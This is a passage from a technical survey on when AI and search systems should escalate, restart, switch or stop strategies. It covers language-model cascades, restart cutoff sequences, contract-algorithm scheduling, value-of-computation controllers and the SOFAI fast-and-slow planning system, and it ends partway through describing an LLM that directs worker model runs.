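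The third row is the main case in which a cascade is the best choice. Suppose a standard attempt costs the company 10 cents and succeeds half the time, while a reasoning attempt costs 60 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. The user values a solution at $1 and counts the wait as a loss of 60 cents for a standard attempt and 70 cents for a reasoning attempt. A standard attempt has an expected value of 50 cents, so it isn't worth the wait, but a reasoning attempt, at 90 cents, is. By Mahmood's formula, the user will stay after a failure if the chance of escalation to the reasoning model is at least 31%. If losing the user costs the company more than 42 cents, its best policy is to start with the standard model and escalate with a probability of exactly 31% after each failure.

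In the fourth row, if the penalty is small, the company can do best by promising to escalate after a failure. The user doesn't think the reasoning model is worth the wait and leaves, which saves the company the cost of further attempts. The analysis counts this as a cascade, although the second model never runs.

Mahmood concludes that cascades are rarely the best policy, but the analysis assumes that a model's chance of success on a task stays the same no matter how often it has failed. This makes repeated attempts with the cheap model look better than they are. If some tasks are too hard for it, each failure is a reason to switch to the costly model, and a cascade becomes more attractive. A good automatic check would also favor cascades, since it could catch some failures before the user had to read them.

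### Whether more than two models help

The break-even condition is unreliable for longer cascades. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with three models that cost 1, 2 and 100 per question. The check on the first model accepts only 10% of its answers, far below the 50% needed to break even against the second model. Yet removing the first model raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22, because the check on the second model rejects the questions that the first had been handling, so they go to the most expensive model.

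Longer cascades can therefore help in principle, and Bouchard tested whether they do in practice. The study used eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7, and five benchmarks covering competition maths, general knowledge exams, trivia, short factual questions and programming. For each of the nine checks and 500 budgets, Bouchard chose the best models and thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 50 random splits.

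The best pair of models beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Longer cascades often looked better on the questions used to choose them, which suggests the extra thresholds partly fitted chance patterns.

Bouchard then replaced the real checks with simulated ones to find out what was limiting the longer cascades. The real checks mostly had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.80. With a simulated AUROC of 0.9, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.44 to 1.07 points. This gain disappeared when the simulated scores, at the same AUROC, also reflected how hard a question was for the other models. Such a check sends on many questions that the later models also get wrong, so the extra attempts add cost without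 producing more right answers.

In the earlier FrugalGPT paper, Chen and colleagues used a cascade of three models but did not compare it with the best pair. Bouchard's results come from one set of models, several of them from 2024. They are also averages over many budgets, so a longer cascade may still be best at a particular budget.

### The delay from a failed first attempt

The main objection to cascades is that a rejected answer wastes time, because the user waits for the cheap model and then for the large one. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, measured both cost and delay at Khan Academy, an education organisation. The task was to judge whether a student's conversation with an AI tutor showed an understanding of a maths concept. Three experts had marked each of 2,100 decisions. The small model gave a judgement and a confidence from 0 to 100, and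 the large model took over when that confidence was below a threshold.

| Small and large model | Share escalated | Agreement with experts (cascade / large model) | Cost saving | Median time in seconds (cascade / large model) | 95th percentile in seconds (cascade / large model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 7% | 0.802 / 0.819 | 76% | 2.1 / 5.3 | 8.2 / 14.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 0.763 / 0.770 | 49% | 1.2 / 3.4 | 10.5 / 11.2 |
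| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 13% | 0.783 / 0.810 | 81% | 1.6 / 9.1 | 14.4 / 36.2 |

Kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The losses for the Claude and GPT pairs were too small to distinguish from chance. The Gemini pair lost more because its small model gave only three different confidence values, nearly all close to 100. Claude Haiku alone reached a kappa of 0.783, so its cascade had little to gain.

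All three cascades were faster than the large model on the median question. The median makes the GPT pair look better than it was, because just over half of its decisions stayed with the small model. The median falls among those quick decisions and reflects little of the delay for the 47% that needed both models.

The same condition applies to average delay as to cost, with times t₁ and t₂ in place of prices. The cascade is faster on average if it accepts more than t₁/t₂ of the answers, which is about 39% for the Claude pair if its average times equal its medians. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the cascade passes the slowest questions to the second model, making its average delay longer than the formula predicts. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) found that the questions on which a fast model was least confident also took a slower reasoning model longest.

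A better check can reduce the delay by rejecting fewer good answers. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* reports times for a German-to-French translation cascade that had to keep 98% of the large model's quality. Starting with a seven-billion-parameter model, the cascade took 3.1 seconds when it escalated at random and 2.3 seconds when it used token probabilities to decide when to escalate.

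Another way is to stop the cheap model early. The system in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) monitors token probabilities as the cheap model writes and switches to the stronger model as soon as the answer seems likely to fail. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) lets the first model decline a question instead of passing it on. Small and large models are often unsure about the same questions, so escalating the hardest ones may only add delay.

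None of this guarantees an answer by a fixed time. At the Claude pair's median times, a six-second limit is long enough to run either model but not both in turn. If the system rejects the small model's answer, it has to return that answer anyway or return nothing. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that strict cost limits cause a similar problem, because every rejection means paying for a full answer from the large model.

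## How long to stay with a strategy: time slices, restarts and doubling

In the examples so far, it is clear when a strategy has failed. A, B and C each run for a fixed time, and a cascade moves on when a check rejects the cheap model's answer. Many searches give no such signal. After ten minutes, a search may be a second away from a solution or stuck for good, and the solver must decide whether to continue without knowing how long the search needs.

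### Heavy tails and fixed cutoffs

Suppose each run of a strategy takes either 1 second or 1,000 seconds, independently at random with equal probability. The average time is 500.5 seconds. If the solver instead restarts the strategy whenever a run hasn't finished after 1 second, each run has a 50% chance of success, so the solver needs two runs, or 2 seconds, on average.

Run times like these have a heavy tail: very long runs are common enough to dominate the average. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out how to choose the cutoff, the time after which the solver abandons a run and starts a new one. If the solver knows the run-time distribution, the best policy is to use the same cutoff every time. Each run is independent of the earlier ones, so after a failure the solver is back where it began, and the cutoff that was best at the start is still best. As *Quickly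 Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* shows, the average time with a cutoff of t is

E[X | X ≤ t] + t × P(X > t) / P(X ≤ t),

where X is the run time without a cutoff. The first term is the average length of the run that succeeds. The second is the time lost on failed runs, which is t for each failure multiplied by the average number of failures before a success. In the example, a cutoff of one second gives 1 + 1 × 0.5/0.5 = 2.

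Restarts don't always help. If the run time is equally likely to be anything between 10 and 20 seconds, every cutoff below 20 makes the average worse. With an exponential distribution, the cutoff makes no difference, because a run that has already lasted a minute is no closer to finishing than a new one. Restarts help greatly when a strategy takes t seconds, where t is a whole number, with a probability proportional to 1/t². Its average run time is infinite without restarts, but about 1.6 seconds with a cutoff of one second.

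### Cutoffs for an unknown distribution

The distribution of run times is rarely known in advance. Doubling the cutoff after every failure can then work badly, though it is an obvious response. In the example with runs of 1 or 1,000 seconds, cutoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on give an average of about 6.5 seconds. The solver is half as likely to reach each new run as the one before, but the run can waste twice as much time, so each doubling adds about half a second to the average. If the slow runs never finished, the average would be infinite.

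Growing the cutoff by half each time, instead of doubling it, brings the average down to about 3 seconds. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* proves that with growth this slow, the average is at most a constant multiple of the strategy's median run time. That bound doesn't help when most runs never finish. If a strategy takes one second 1% of the time and otherwise runs forever, a fixed cutoff of one second solves the problem in 100 seconds on average, while the average for cutoffs that grow by half is infinite.

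Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman found a sequence of cutoffs that avoids this problem:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

To extend the sequence, the solver repeats everything so far and adds the next power of two. The sequence works because it divides time almost equally among the cutoffs. The first seven runs include four of one second, two of two seconds and one of four seconds, so each length gets four seconds. The solver therefore soon spends a fair share of its time on runs close to the best cutoff, whatever that is. The loss is limited because the number of lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total time. If the solver needs T seconds on average with the best fixed cutoff, it needs at most a constant times T log T with the sequence. Luby and colleagues proved that no other method can guarantee a better rate of growth without knowing the distribution of run times.

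In the example with runs of 1 or 1,000 seconds, the sequence takes about 2.2 seconds on average, close to the best possible 2. For the strategy that succeeds 1% of the time, the sequence takes about three times as long as using the best cutoff.

*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* adds a simpler method that picks each cutoff at random. The solver chooses a cutoff of t seconds with probability 6/(π²t²), so about 61% of runs get one second, 15% get two and 7% get three. The logarithmic guarantee still holds, apart from a small chance that the solver draws an extremely long cutoff. Several processors can each draw their own cutoffs without communicating.

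### Restarting or suspending a run

A solver can suspend a run and resume it later instead of abandoning it. Suspending preserves the work done so far but takes up memory, while restarting discards that work but gives a randomized strategy another chance at a lucky run. Restarting a deterministic strategy with the same cutoff only repeats the failure, so the solver must either resume the old run or allow a longer one. Streeter and colleagues' planning schedule was slower when it restarted programs instead of resuming them.

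One way to use suspended runs is to follow the 1, 1, 2 sequence but keep the abandoned runs. When the sequence calls for a longer run, the solver resumes an abandoned one instead of starting from zero. Another way is to run many copies at different speeds, with the second at half the speed of the first, the third at a third, and so on. In theory, suspending runs improves the average running time by at most a constant factor.

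Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts*, tested these methods on motion planning, where a program must find a path for a robot through obstacles. Their main planner grows a tree of reachable positions by picking positions at random. If it explores the entrance to a narrow gap badly at the start, it may take far longer to get through. The tests used 12 processor threads and a limit of 3,000 seconds. "No restarts" means they ran 12 independent copies of the planner in parallel until one finished.

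| Task | No restarts | 1, 1, 2 sequence | Random cutoffs (1/t²) | Sequence with suspended runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block through a hole in a wall | 117 s (100%) | 15 s (100%) | 18 s (100%) | 20 s (100%) |
| Robot arm reaching into a shelf | 733 s (60%) | 463 s (100%) | 478 s (99%) | 368 s (100%) |
| Rod entering a trap through a funnel | – (0%) | 1,148 s (61%) | 1,156 s (62%) | 853 s (57%) |
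| Point robot in a maze | 125 s (100%) | 319 s (100%) | 247 s (100%) | 221 s (100%) |

The percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded within the limit, and the average times include only the successful attempts. Most cells are based on 100 attempts, but Amato and colleagues stopped the tests without restarts early on the arm (after 42 attempts) and the trap (after 61) because so few were succeeding.

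They included the maze because it is the exception. They used a different planner there, whose run times varied little. That planner had almost no chance of finishing within a few seconds, so the short runs were wasted. Suspending runs recovered part of the loss. It also helped with the robot arm but not with the block, where a lucky run finishes almost at once and there is little work to save.

Restarts also helped a single thread. The planner solved the arm problem in 7 of 100 attempts without restarts, 37 with the 1, 1, 2 sequence and 45 when the sequence could resume suspended runs. It solved 40 by running copies at different speeds, but that method did badly on larger machines. With 96 threads, it solved the trap problem in 68 of 100 attempts, while the other restart methods always succeeded. Amato and colleagues suspect that the computer couldn't handle so many suspended processes.

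On the larger machine, they also measured how much time is lost by not knowing the best cutoff. For the arm, solving took 48 seconds on average with the best fixed cutoff they tried, three seconds, and 58 with the sequence. This loss is much smaller than the worst-case theory allows.

Reasoning models allow a partial restart, because they write out a chain of thought before answering and a system can discard only part of that text. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a restart that keeps the beginning of the chain, cuts off the rest and adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch. Making the model continue can reduce accuracy. In a test in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), whenever a model finished before using up its budget of 32,000 tokens, the system deleted the ending, added the word "Wait" and let the model continue. Answers became longer, but in almost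 all cases accuracy was lower than with ordinary use, because the model reopened settled steps and drifted to a wrong answer. Extra time is only safe if the strategy keeps its earlier result and can tell whether the new one is better.

### Taking turns with doubling budgets

With several strategies, the solver must also decide when to return to one it has left. Round-robin scheduling gives each strategy a turn in a fixed order, then starts again. In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) built a simulated agent that uses its strategies this way. Each day it starts in the middle of a 15 × 15 grid and has to reach food in one corner. Barriers fill 30% of the cells, and the agent sees only the cells next to it. About a tenth of the barriers move overnight, and 2% of the agent's moves go astray.

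The agent follows one strategy at a time from a list in order of priority. It switches to the next when the current strategy can't suggest a legal move or has used up its time budget. In the main tests, every strategy starts the day with a budget of five steps, and a strategy's budget doubles each time the agent returns to it. Waiting strategies keep recording what the agent sees and does, so one that builds a map has an up-to-date map when its turn comes.

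In the greedy strategy, the agent follows the smell of food and takes any step that brings it closer to the food. This fails when barriers block all such steps. One fallback is a random walk that avoids turning straight back, and another is to move to the neighbouring cell the agent has visited least that day. In the most elaborate strategy, the agent remembers where barriers and food were on previous days, estimates how likely they are to still be there, and plans a path.

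| Strategies, in order of priority | Average steps to food | Steps on the worst day |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 536 | 5,700 |
| Least visited | 250 | 1,500 |
| Greedy, random walk | 200 | 3,300 |
| Greedy, least visited | 99 | 1,800 |
| Map, least visited | 80 | 1,700 |
| Shortest path with perfect knowledge | 15.5 | 51 |

Combining the map, the greedy strategy and the least-visited strategy brought the average down to 56 steps. Much of the difference between the combinations comes from unusually long runs. The median was 37 steps for the greedy strategy with a random walk and 35 for the map with the least-visited strategy, although their averages were 200 and 80. The map depends on the agent knowing where it is, so its advantage shrank as more moves went astray, and eventually the greedy strategy with a random walk did better.

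Madani and colleagues then compared the doubling budgets with fixed ones:

| Strategies | Doubling from 5 | Fixed 5 | Fixed 10 | Fixed 20 | Fixed 40 | Fixed 60 | Fixed 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random walk | 200 | never finishes | 263 | 127 | 164 | 209 | 229 |
| Map, least visited | 80 | 89 | 92 | 83 | 94 | 118 | 117 |

With a fixed budget of five steps, the greedy strategy leads the agent into a dead end, the random walk takes it part of the way out, and the greedy strategy leads it back in. Doubling eventually makes the random walk long enough for the agent to escape. For the map, doubling was better than every fixed budget. With the greedy strategy, the agent needed over a third fewer steps under a fixed budget of 20 steps than under doubling. On a 30 × 30 grid, doubling often took the greedy agent twice as many steps as a well-chosen fixed budget. Doubling therefore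 mainly protects against a bad choice of budget. Madani and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead learn a good starting budget from previous days.

A time limit matters less for a strategy that can detect its own failure. In an earlier version of the tests, the greedy strategy could run until it was blocked, and the agents needed somewhat fewer steps overall.

These comparisons count steps but not computing time. This favours the agent with the map, which has to plan every morning and whenever the old plan fails. On a typical day after the first, it planned five or six times, with up to five path searches each time. With the least-visited strategy as the fallback for both, the map saved 19 steps a day compared with the greedy strategy. That advantage would disappear if each planning session took as long as roughly three or four steps. On the other hand, the greedy strategy is given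 a sense of smell, while the agent with the map has to find the food and remember where it was.

### When the interruption comes without warning

Sometimes a solver doesn't control when its time runs out. An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any moment and returns its best answer so far. Hill climbing is one, since it always has a complete answer, even if a faulty one. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if it stops early. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) point out in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* that contract algorithms are still often easier to design and maintain.

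If the deadline is known, the solver can run a contract algorithm once for that length of time. If the deadline is unknown, it can run the algorithm repeatedly for longer and longer times and return the result of the last finished run. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein suggested running times of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, when the solver has spent the time but has no new answer.

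| Length of run | Finishes at | Longest run finished just before | Elapsed time ÷ that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.88 |

The run of length 2ᵏ finishes at time 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, and the longest run finished before it has length 2ᵏ⁻¹. The ratio of that finishing time to the earlier run's length is 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches 4 but stays below it. So whenever the interruption comes, the longest finished run has lasted at least a quarter of the elapsed time, and just over half if a run has just finished. This guarantee covers only running time. The loss in quality depends on the algorithm, and may be tiny if its answers barely improve after the first few minutes.

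Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is a times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches a²/(a − 1), as Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, note. This can be written as

(a − 1) + 1/(a − 1) + 2.

A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1. The ratio is therefore smallest at a = 2, where it is 4. Growing by a factor of either 1.5 or 3 gives 4.5.

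Schedules that don't grow at a steady rate can't do better either. Bernstein and colleagues prove this for any number of processors, and the argument is short for one. Suppose a schedule guarantees a ratio of R, and let Hₖ be the time when its k-th run finishes. Each run must be longer than the one before, or it would be useless. Just before run k + 1 finishes, the longest finished run is the k-th, which has a length of Hₖ − Hₖ₋₁. The guarantee therefore requires

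Hₖ₊₁ ≤ R(Hₖ − Hₖ₋₁).

Let p be Hₖ/Hₖ₋₁, the factor by which the elapsed time grew during the k-th run. Dividing both sides by Hₖ shows that the next growth factor is at most R(1 − 1/p). Since (p − 2)² can't be negative, 1 − 1/p is at most p/4, so the next growth factor is at most Rp/4. If R were less than 4, the growth factor would shrink by at least a fixed proportion with every run and eventually fall below 1. Some run would then have to finish before the one preceding it, which is impossible.

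A robot searching for a goal on a line, without knowing which direction to go, faces nearly the same problem. It goes a short distance one way, returns, goes further the other way, and so on. According to Bernstein and colleagues, a schedule with a ratio of r corresponds to a search that takes at most 1 + 2r times as long as walking straight to the goal, or nine times as long when r = 4.

More processors reduce the loss. On m processors, the best schedule makes each run (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before and gives the runs to the processors in turn. The ratio is then

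(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m.

This is 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two, 1.9 for four and 1.4 for ten, and it approaches 1 as m grows. Adding processors saves only wall-clock time, since total work grows with the number of processors. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* extends the result to several problems that share the processors, when an interruption may come at any time.

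### Predicting the interruption

A rough idea of when the interruption will come also helps. Suppose the predicted time is 30 minutes. With runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes, the last would finish at 31 minutes, so the solver would have to return the eight-minute result. Angelopoulos and Kamali scale the whole schedule so that a run finishes exactly at the predicted time. The last runs then take 3.75, 7.5 and 15 minutes, after a series of shorter ones, so the solver can return a 15-minute result. The ratio is 2 instead of 4 if the prediction is right, and still at most 4 if it is wrong, because the schedule still doubles.

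Someone who trusts the prediction more can accept a weaker guarantee. If each run is three times as long as the one before, the run that ends at the 30-minute mark takes 20 minutes. The ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run is 1.5 if the prediction is right but can reach 4.5 if it is wrong.

But this improvement is lost if the interruption comes even one second early, because the 15-minute run hasn't finished and the solver has only the result of the 7.5-minute run. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, prove that every schedule with a ratio of 2 for a correct prediction and 4 in the worst case has this weakness. A simple remedy is to aim to finish a little early, say at 27 minutes. The last run then takes 13.5 minutes and the ratio at 30 minutes is 2.2, but the solver still has that run's result if the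 interruption comes up to three minutes early.

A prediction can also be a probability distribution or a list of possible times. For any distribution over interruption times, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues show how to choose a doubling schedule so that the average interruption time is at most about 2.77 times the average length of the longest finished run, while the worst-case ratio stays at 4. With a list of k possible times, the ratio is at most 2^(2 − 1/k) if one of them is right, which is 2 for a single time, 2.8 for two and 3.2 for three. In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025) choose the schedule by how well it does over a range of prediction errors. In their experiments, these schedules did better than both the one that treats the prediction as exact and the one that finishes early by a fixed margin.

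## Controllers that choose, stop and switch strategies

The schedules in the last section fix every running time before the work starts. A controller can instead decide during the work, when it has more information: features of the problem, the current strategy's progress, that strategy's confidence in its answer, and the time left. At each decision it can start a strategy, let the running one continue, switch to another, or stop and return the best answer so far.

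Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat these choices as a decision problem of their own. The state is everything that the computations so far have revealed. The actions are the computations still available, plus one that ends the thinking and commits to an option. If each computation costs c, the controller should maximise

E[max μᵢ − cN],

where N is the number of computations it runs and μᵢ is the expected value of option i when it stops. A controller can therefore do badly by picking a poor option or by taking too long to pick a good one.

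### The value of a computation

*Principles of metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision minus the loss caused by the delay. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) specifies that both terms include the effects of later computations, assuming the solver chooses those optimally. The controller runs the computation with the highest value and stops when no value is positive. A computation that cannot affect the decision, even through later computations, only adds delay.

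How much harm a delay does depends on the situation. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a Mars rover that has to plan its next move while a sandstorm approaches. Planning uses power, and a rover that plans for too long may still be in the open when the storm arrives.

An example adapted from Hay and colleagues shows how the calculation works. A solver must commit to one of two methods for a job. Success is worth 180 minutes of its time, and failure is worth nothing. The old method works half the time. The new method works either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The solver can test the new method on a simulated problem in one minute.

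Before any test, both methods are worth 90 minutes. If a test succeeds, the chance that the new method is the good version rises from 1/2 to 2/3, making it worth 100 minutes. If the test fails, the solver uses the old method, worth 90. The average is 95, so one test gains five minutes and takes one.

Each success doubles the odds that the new method is the good version, and each failure halves them, so only the number of successes minus the number of failures matters.

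| Lead | Value of stopping now (minutes) | Value of testing again and then continuing in the best way (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 90 | 89.6 |
| −1 | 90 | 91.4 |
| 0 | 90 | 95.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 101.4 |
| 2 | 108 | 107.6 |

The solver should keep testing while the lead is −1, 0 or 1, and stop when it reaches −2 or 2. At −2, one more test would take more time than it saves. This policy takes 3.6 tests on average, but the number of tests has no fixed limit, because each pair of tests has a 4/9 chance of returning the lead to zero. Hay and colleagues prove that the average time the best policy spends on testing never exceeds the value of perfect information. Here, knowing for certain which version the new method is would be worth 15 minutes.

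### Looking only one step ahead

The last column of the table requires the solver to work through everything that might happen later. Russell and Wefald used a much simpler rule, evaluating each computation as if it were the last.

In the example, this rule stops too early because it looks only one test ahead. At a lead of −1, another success would make the two methods equally good again, and another failure would confirm the old method. The job is worth 90 minutes either way, so one more test on its own gains nothing and takes a minute. But two more tests have a 2/9 chance of both succeeding, which would make the new method the better choice. The same happens in reverse at a lead of 1. The one-step rule therefore always stops after one test, and its result is worth 94 minutes instead of 95.4.

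Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule recommends another computation, the best policy also continues, so the rule can stop too early but not too late. According to Callaway and colleagues, the rule is the best policy when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. This condition fails in their example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that the storm then hits does great harm. One simulation may not be enough to rule out an evacuation, but two or more could be, so a manager who looks only one step ahead may see no point in running any.

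The rule can still be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald, who invented the rule, call its one-step assumption "untenable in general", but their Othello program used the rule to choose which moves to examine. It soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the difference came from how they chose which positions to examine.

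### Choosing an algorithm before starting

A controller can also make its main decision before any strategy has run. It measures some features of the problem, predicts how each algorithm would do on it, and runs the most promising one. John Rice named this the algorithm selection problem in 1976. In Minton and colleagues' experiments, backtracking beat hill climbing on sparse networks, so counting a network's connections would help to choose between them. Routers that pick a language model from the question alone also select an algorithm in this way.

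The measurement is worth making only if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose that in the earlier example with strategies A, B and C, the problems come in two kinds. On easy problems, 60% of the total, A succeeds half the time and B always does. On hard problems, A and B always fail. Their overall success rates are still 30% and 60%, and C solves 95% of either kind. If the solver can't tell which kind a problem is, its best order is A, B, C, which takes 16.5 minutes on average. If it can, it tries A and then B on easy problems and goes straight to C on hard ones, which takes 14.1 minutes on average. The measurement is therefore worth making if it takes less than 2.4 minutes.

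This saving assumes that the check is always right. If it is wrong one time in ten, the saving shrinks to about half a minute, mainly because some easy problems go to C and take thirty minutes instead of three or four. A quick check that is often wrong can take more time overall than it saves.

### Watching a run

Features measured at the start can't predict bad luck later, so a controller may also monitor the run itself. Suppose a search takes 60 minutes if all goes well, but has a 40% chance of getting stuck at some random moment. Each check interrupts the search for half a minute and shows whether it is stuck. Without checks, the solver detects this only after 60 minutes. The table gives the average time lost, counting the checks and the time spent on a stuck search.

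| Looks | Average time lost (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Never | 12.0 |
| Every 20 minutes | 4.9 |
| Every 12 minutes | 4.2 |
| Every 5 minutes | 5.6 |
| Every minute | 24.0 |

Checking every minute is twice as bad as never checking. In this kind of problem, the best interval between checks grows roughly with the square root of the overhead of each check, so checks with four times the overhead should be about half as frequent.

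Some algorithms provide a measure of their progress with little extra computation. Lin's controller works with a planner that keeps an upper and a lower limit on the cost of the best plan. The limits move closer together as the planner runs, and a wide gap suggests that more planning could still help. The controller uses the limits to estimate the gain from one more round of planning, and if the gain is smaller than the cost of that round, the agent acts on its current plan. This is the one-step rule again, but the controller repeats the calculation at every step, so an agent that has stopped planning can start again later. In Lin's experiments, the method did best on problems where choosing well when to plan could help a lot.

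### SOFAI: a fast solver, a slow planner and a controller

SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", is a system design that combines all these kinds of information. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, based it on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. A fast solver always goes first, using past experience to propose an answer and reporting its confidence in that answer. A controller, called the metacognitive module, then accepts the answer or calls a slow solver that reasons about the problem.

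The controller works in two phases so that it doesn't waste time on easy decisions. In the first phase, it accepts the fast answer if confidence is high enough for what is at stake, or if there is too little time or memory left to deliberate. Otherwise, in the second phase, it calls the slow solver only if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. This comparison estimates the value of computation for a single, large step.

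Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, built a version for planning problems, in which a program must find a sequence of actions that reaches a set of goals. With its standard settings, the controller works as follows:

1. It multiplies the fast solver's confidence by h, the average share of goals that the fast solver's earlier plans reached. Until there are 20 such plans, h is 1.
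2. If the system has solved at least 20 problems of this type and the result is 0.6 or more, it accepts the fast plan.
3. Otherwise it estimates how hard the problem is from features such as the number of agents and possible actions, looks up the average time for problems of that difficulty, and divides it by the time left. If this ratio, r, is above 1, the slow planner probably won't finish, so the controller accepts the fast plan.
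4. If there is enough time, it calls the slow planner when 1 − 0.4r is greater than Ch, where C is the share of goals that the fast plan reaches. In 4% of cases it skips this comparison and tries the fast plan, to collect more experience with the fast solver.

In every case, a fast plan that reaches fewer than half of the goals is unacceptable, and the slow planner takes over.

Suppose the slow planner is expected to need half of the remaining time and the fast solver's record is 0.9. The left side of the comparison is then 0.8. A fast plan that reaches 70% of the goals scores 0.63, so the controller calls the slow planner. If the fast plan reaches 90% of the goals, it scores 0.81 and the controller keeps it.

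The rule assumes that the slow planner will reach every goal if it has enough time, and uses an average to estimate how much time is enough. Averages can be misleading when the time limit is fixed. This matters less when the fast plan is acceptable, because the controller can still return it if the slow planner runs out of time.

### What SOFAI gained in planning tests

Fabiano and colleagues tested the system on two sets of problems. The first had 700 problems in which a robot arm rearranges between 4 and 13 blocks, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The slow planner was Fast Downward, a leading program for such tasks. The second had 240 problems about a coin in a locked box, with a limit of 90 seconds each. Plans for these are much harder to find because they must also control which agents know which side of the coin faces up. The slow planner here was EFP 2.0, a specialised program.

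They tried several fast solvers. One returned the stored plan from the most similar past problem. Another, Plansformer, was a language model trained to write plans, and it could handle only the blocks problems. A third picked a stored plan at random as a baseline.

| System | Problems solved | Average time (seconds) | Average share of goals reached | Fast plans used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocks (700 problems)** | | | | |
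| Fast Downward alone | 586 | 12.3 | 84% | 0 |
| SOFAI with the most similar plan | 593 | 11.6 | 79% | 151 |
| SOFAI with Plansformer | 671 | 18.7 | 89% | 626 |
| SOFAI with a random plan | 587 | 12.2 | 80% | 68 |
| **Coin in the box (240 problems)** | | | | |
| EFP 2.0 alone | 149 | 42.7 | 62% | 0 |
| SOFAI with the most similar plan | 222 | 14.5 | 81% | 86 |
| SOFAI with a random plan | 181 | 27.8 | 66% | 69 |

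A problem counts as solved if the plan reaches at least half of the goals. This favours SOFAI, because the slow planners return either a complete plan or nothing. Unsolved problems count as taking the full time limit and reaching no goals, which makes the share of goals reached a fairer comparison. On the blocks problems, using the most similar plan solved seven more problems than Fast Downward alone but reached fewer goals overall.

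SOFAI with Plansformer solved more problems than Fast Downward, but the figures imply that it took about 17 seconds per solved problem, excluding time spent on unsolved ones, while Fast Downward took about 3. Fast Downward was quicker on the small problems and often ran out of time on the large ones. A controller that ran Fast Downward for the first few seconds before trying Plansformer might therefore have done better than one that always starts with the language model as its "fast" solver.

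The gains were larger on the coin problems, where SOFAI with the most similar plan solved 73 more problems than EFP 2.0 in a third of the time. But SOFAI with a random plan also solved 32 more than EFP 2.0, so a good part of the improvement comes from accepting partial plans. Some of these problems may have no complete solution, and then a partial plan is the best possible answer. Fabiano and colleagues note that the controller could require complete plans, but the table doesn't show how many problems it would then solve.

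The slow planner's solutions also become examples for the fast solver, a benefit that the controller's comparison leaves out. In one variant for the coin problems, the system chose between two measures of similarity and used 115 fast plans instead of 86. It solved only 197 problems, which Fabiano and colleagues attribute to its collecting fewer new solutions. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) describes later designs in which the slow solver's answers improve the fast solver over time. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) criticises earlier systems of this kind for choosing one solver per problem without letting the two work together.

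### A language model that directs other model runs

Language models can also act as controllers. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta gave one model run the task of directing others, the workers. Each worker is either a single call to the model or a coding agent that can edit files and run programs. The system stores everything the workers produce, and the controller keeps only a short written account of progress. It works in cycles of four stages:

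- Assess: update the account with the workers' latest results.
- Propose: list possible next steps, such as a new attempt, a repair or a check of one part of a proof. The controller doesn't get the remaining budget at this stage, so it can also consider expensive options.
- Evaluate: choose one of these steps in view of the remaining budget. The model makes this judgement in words, without calculating a value of computation.
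- Dispatch: write instructions for the workers and select the earlier results each should see, or stop and submit a stored answer.

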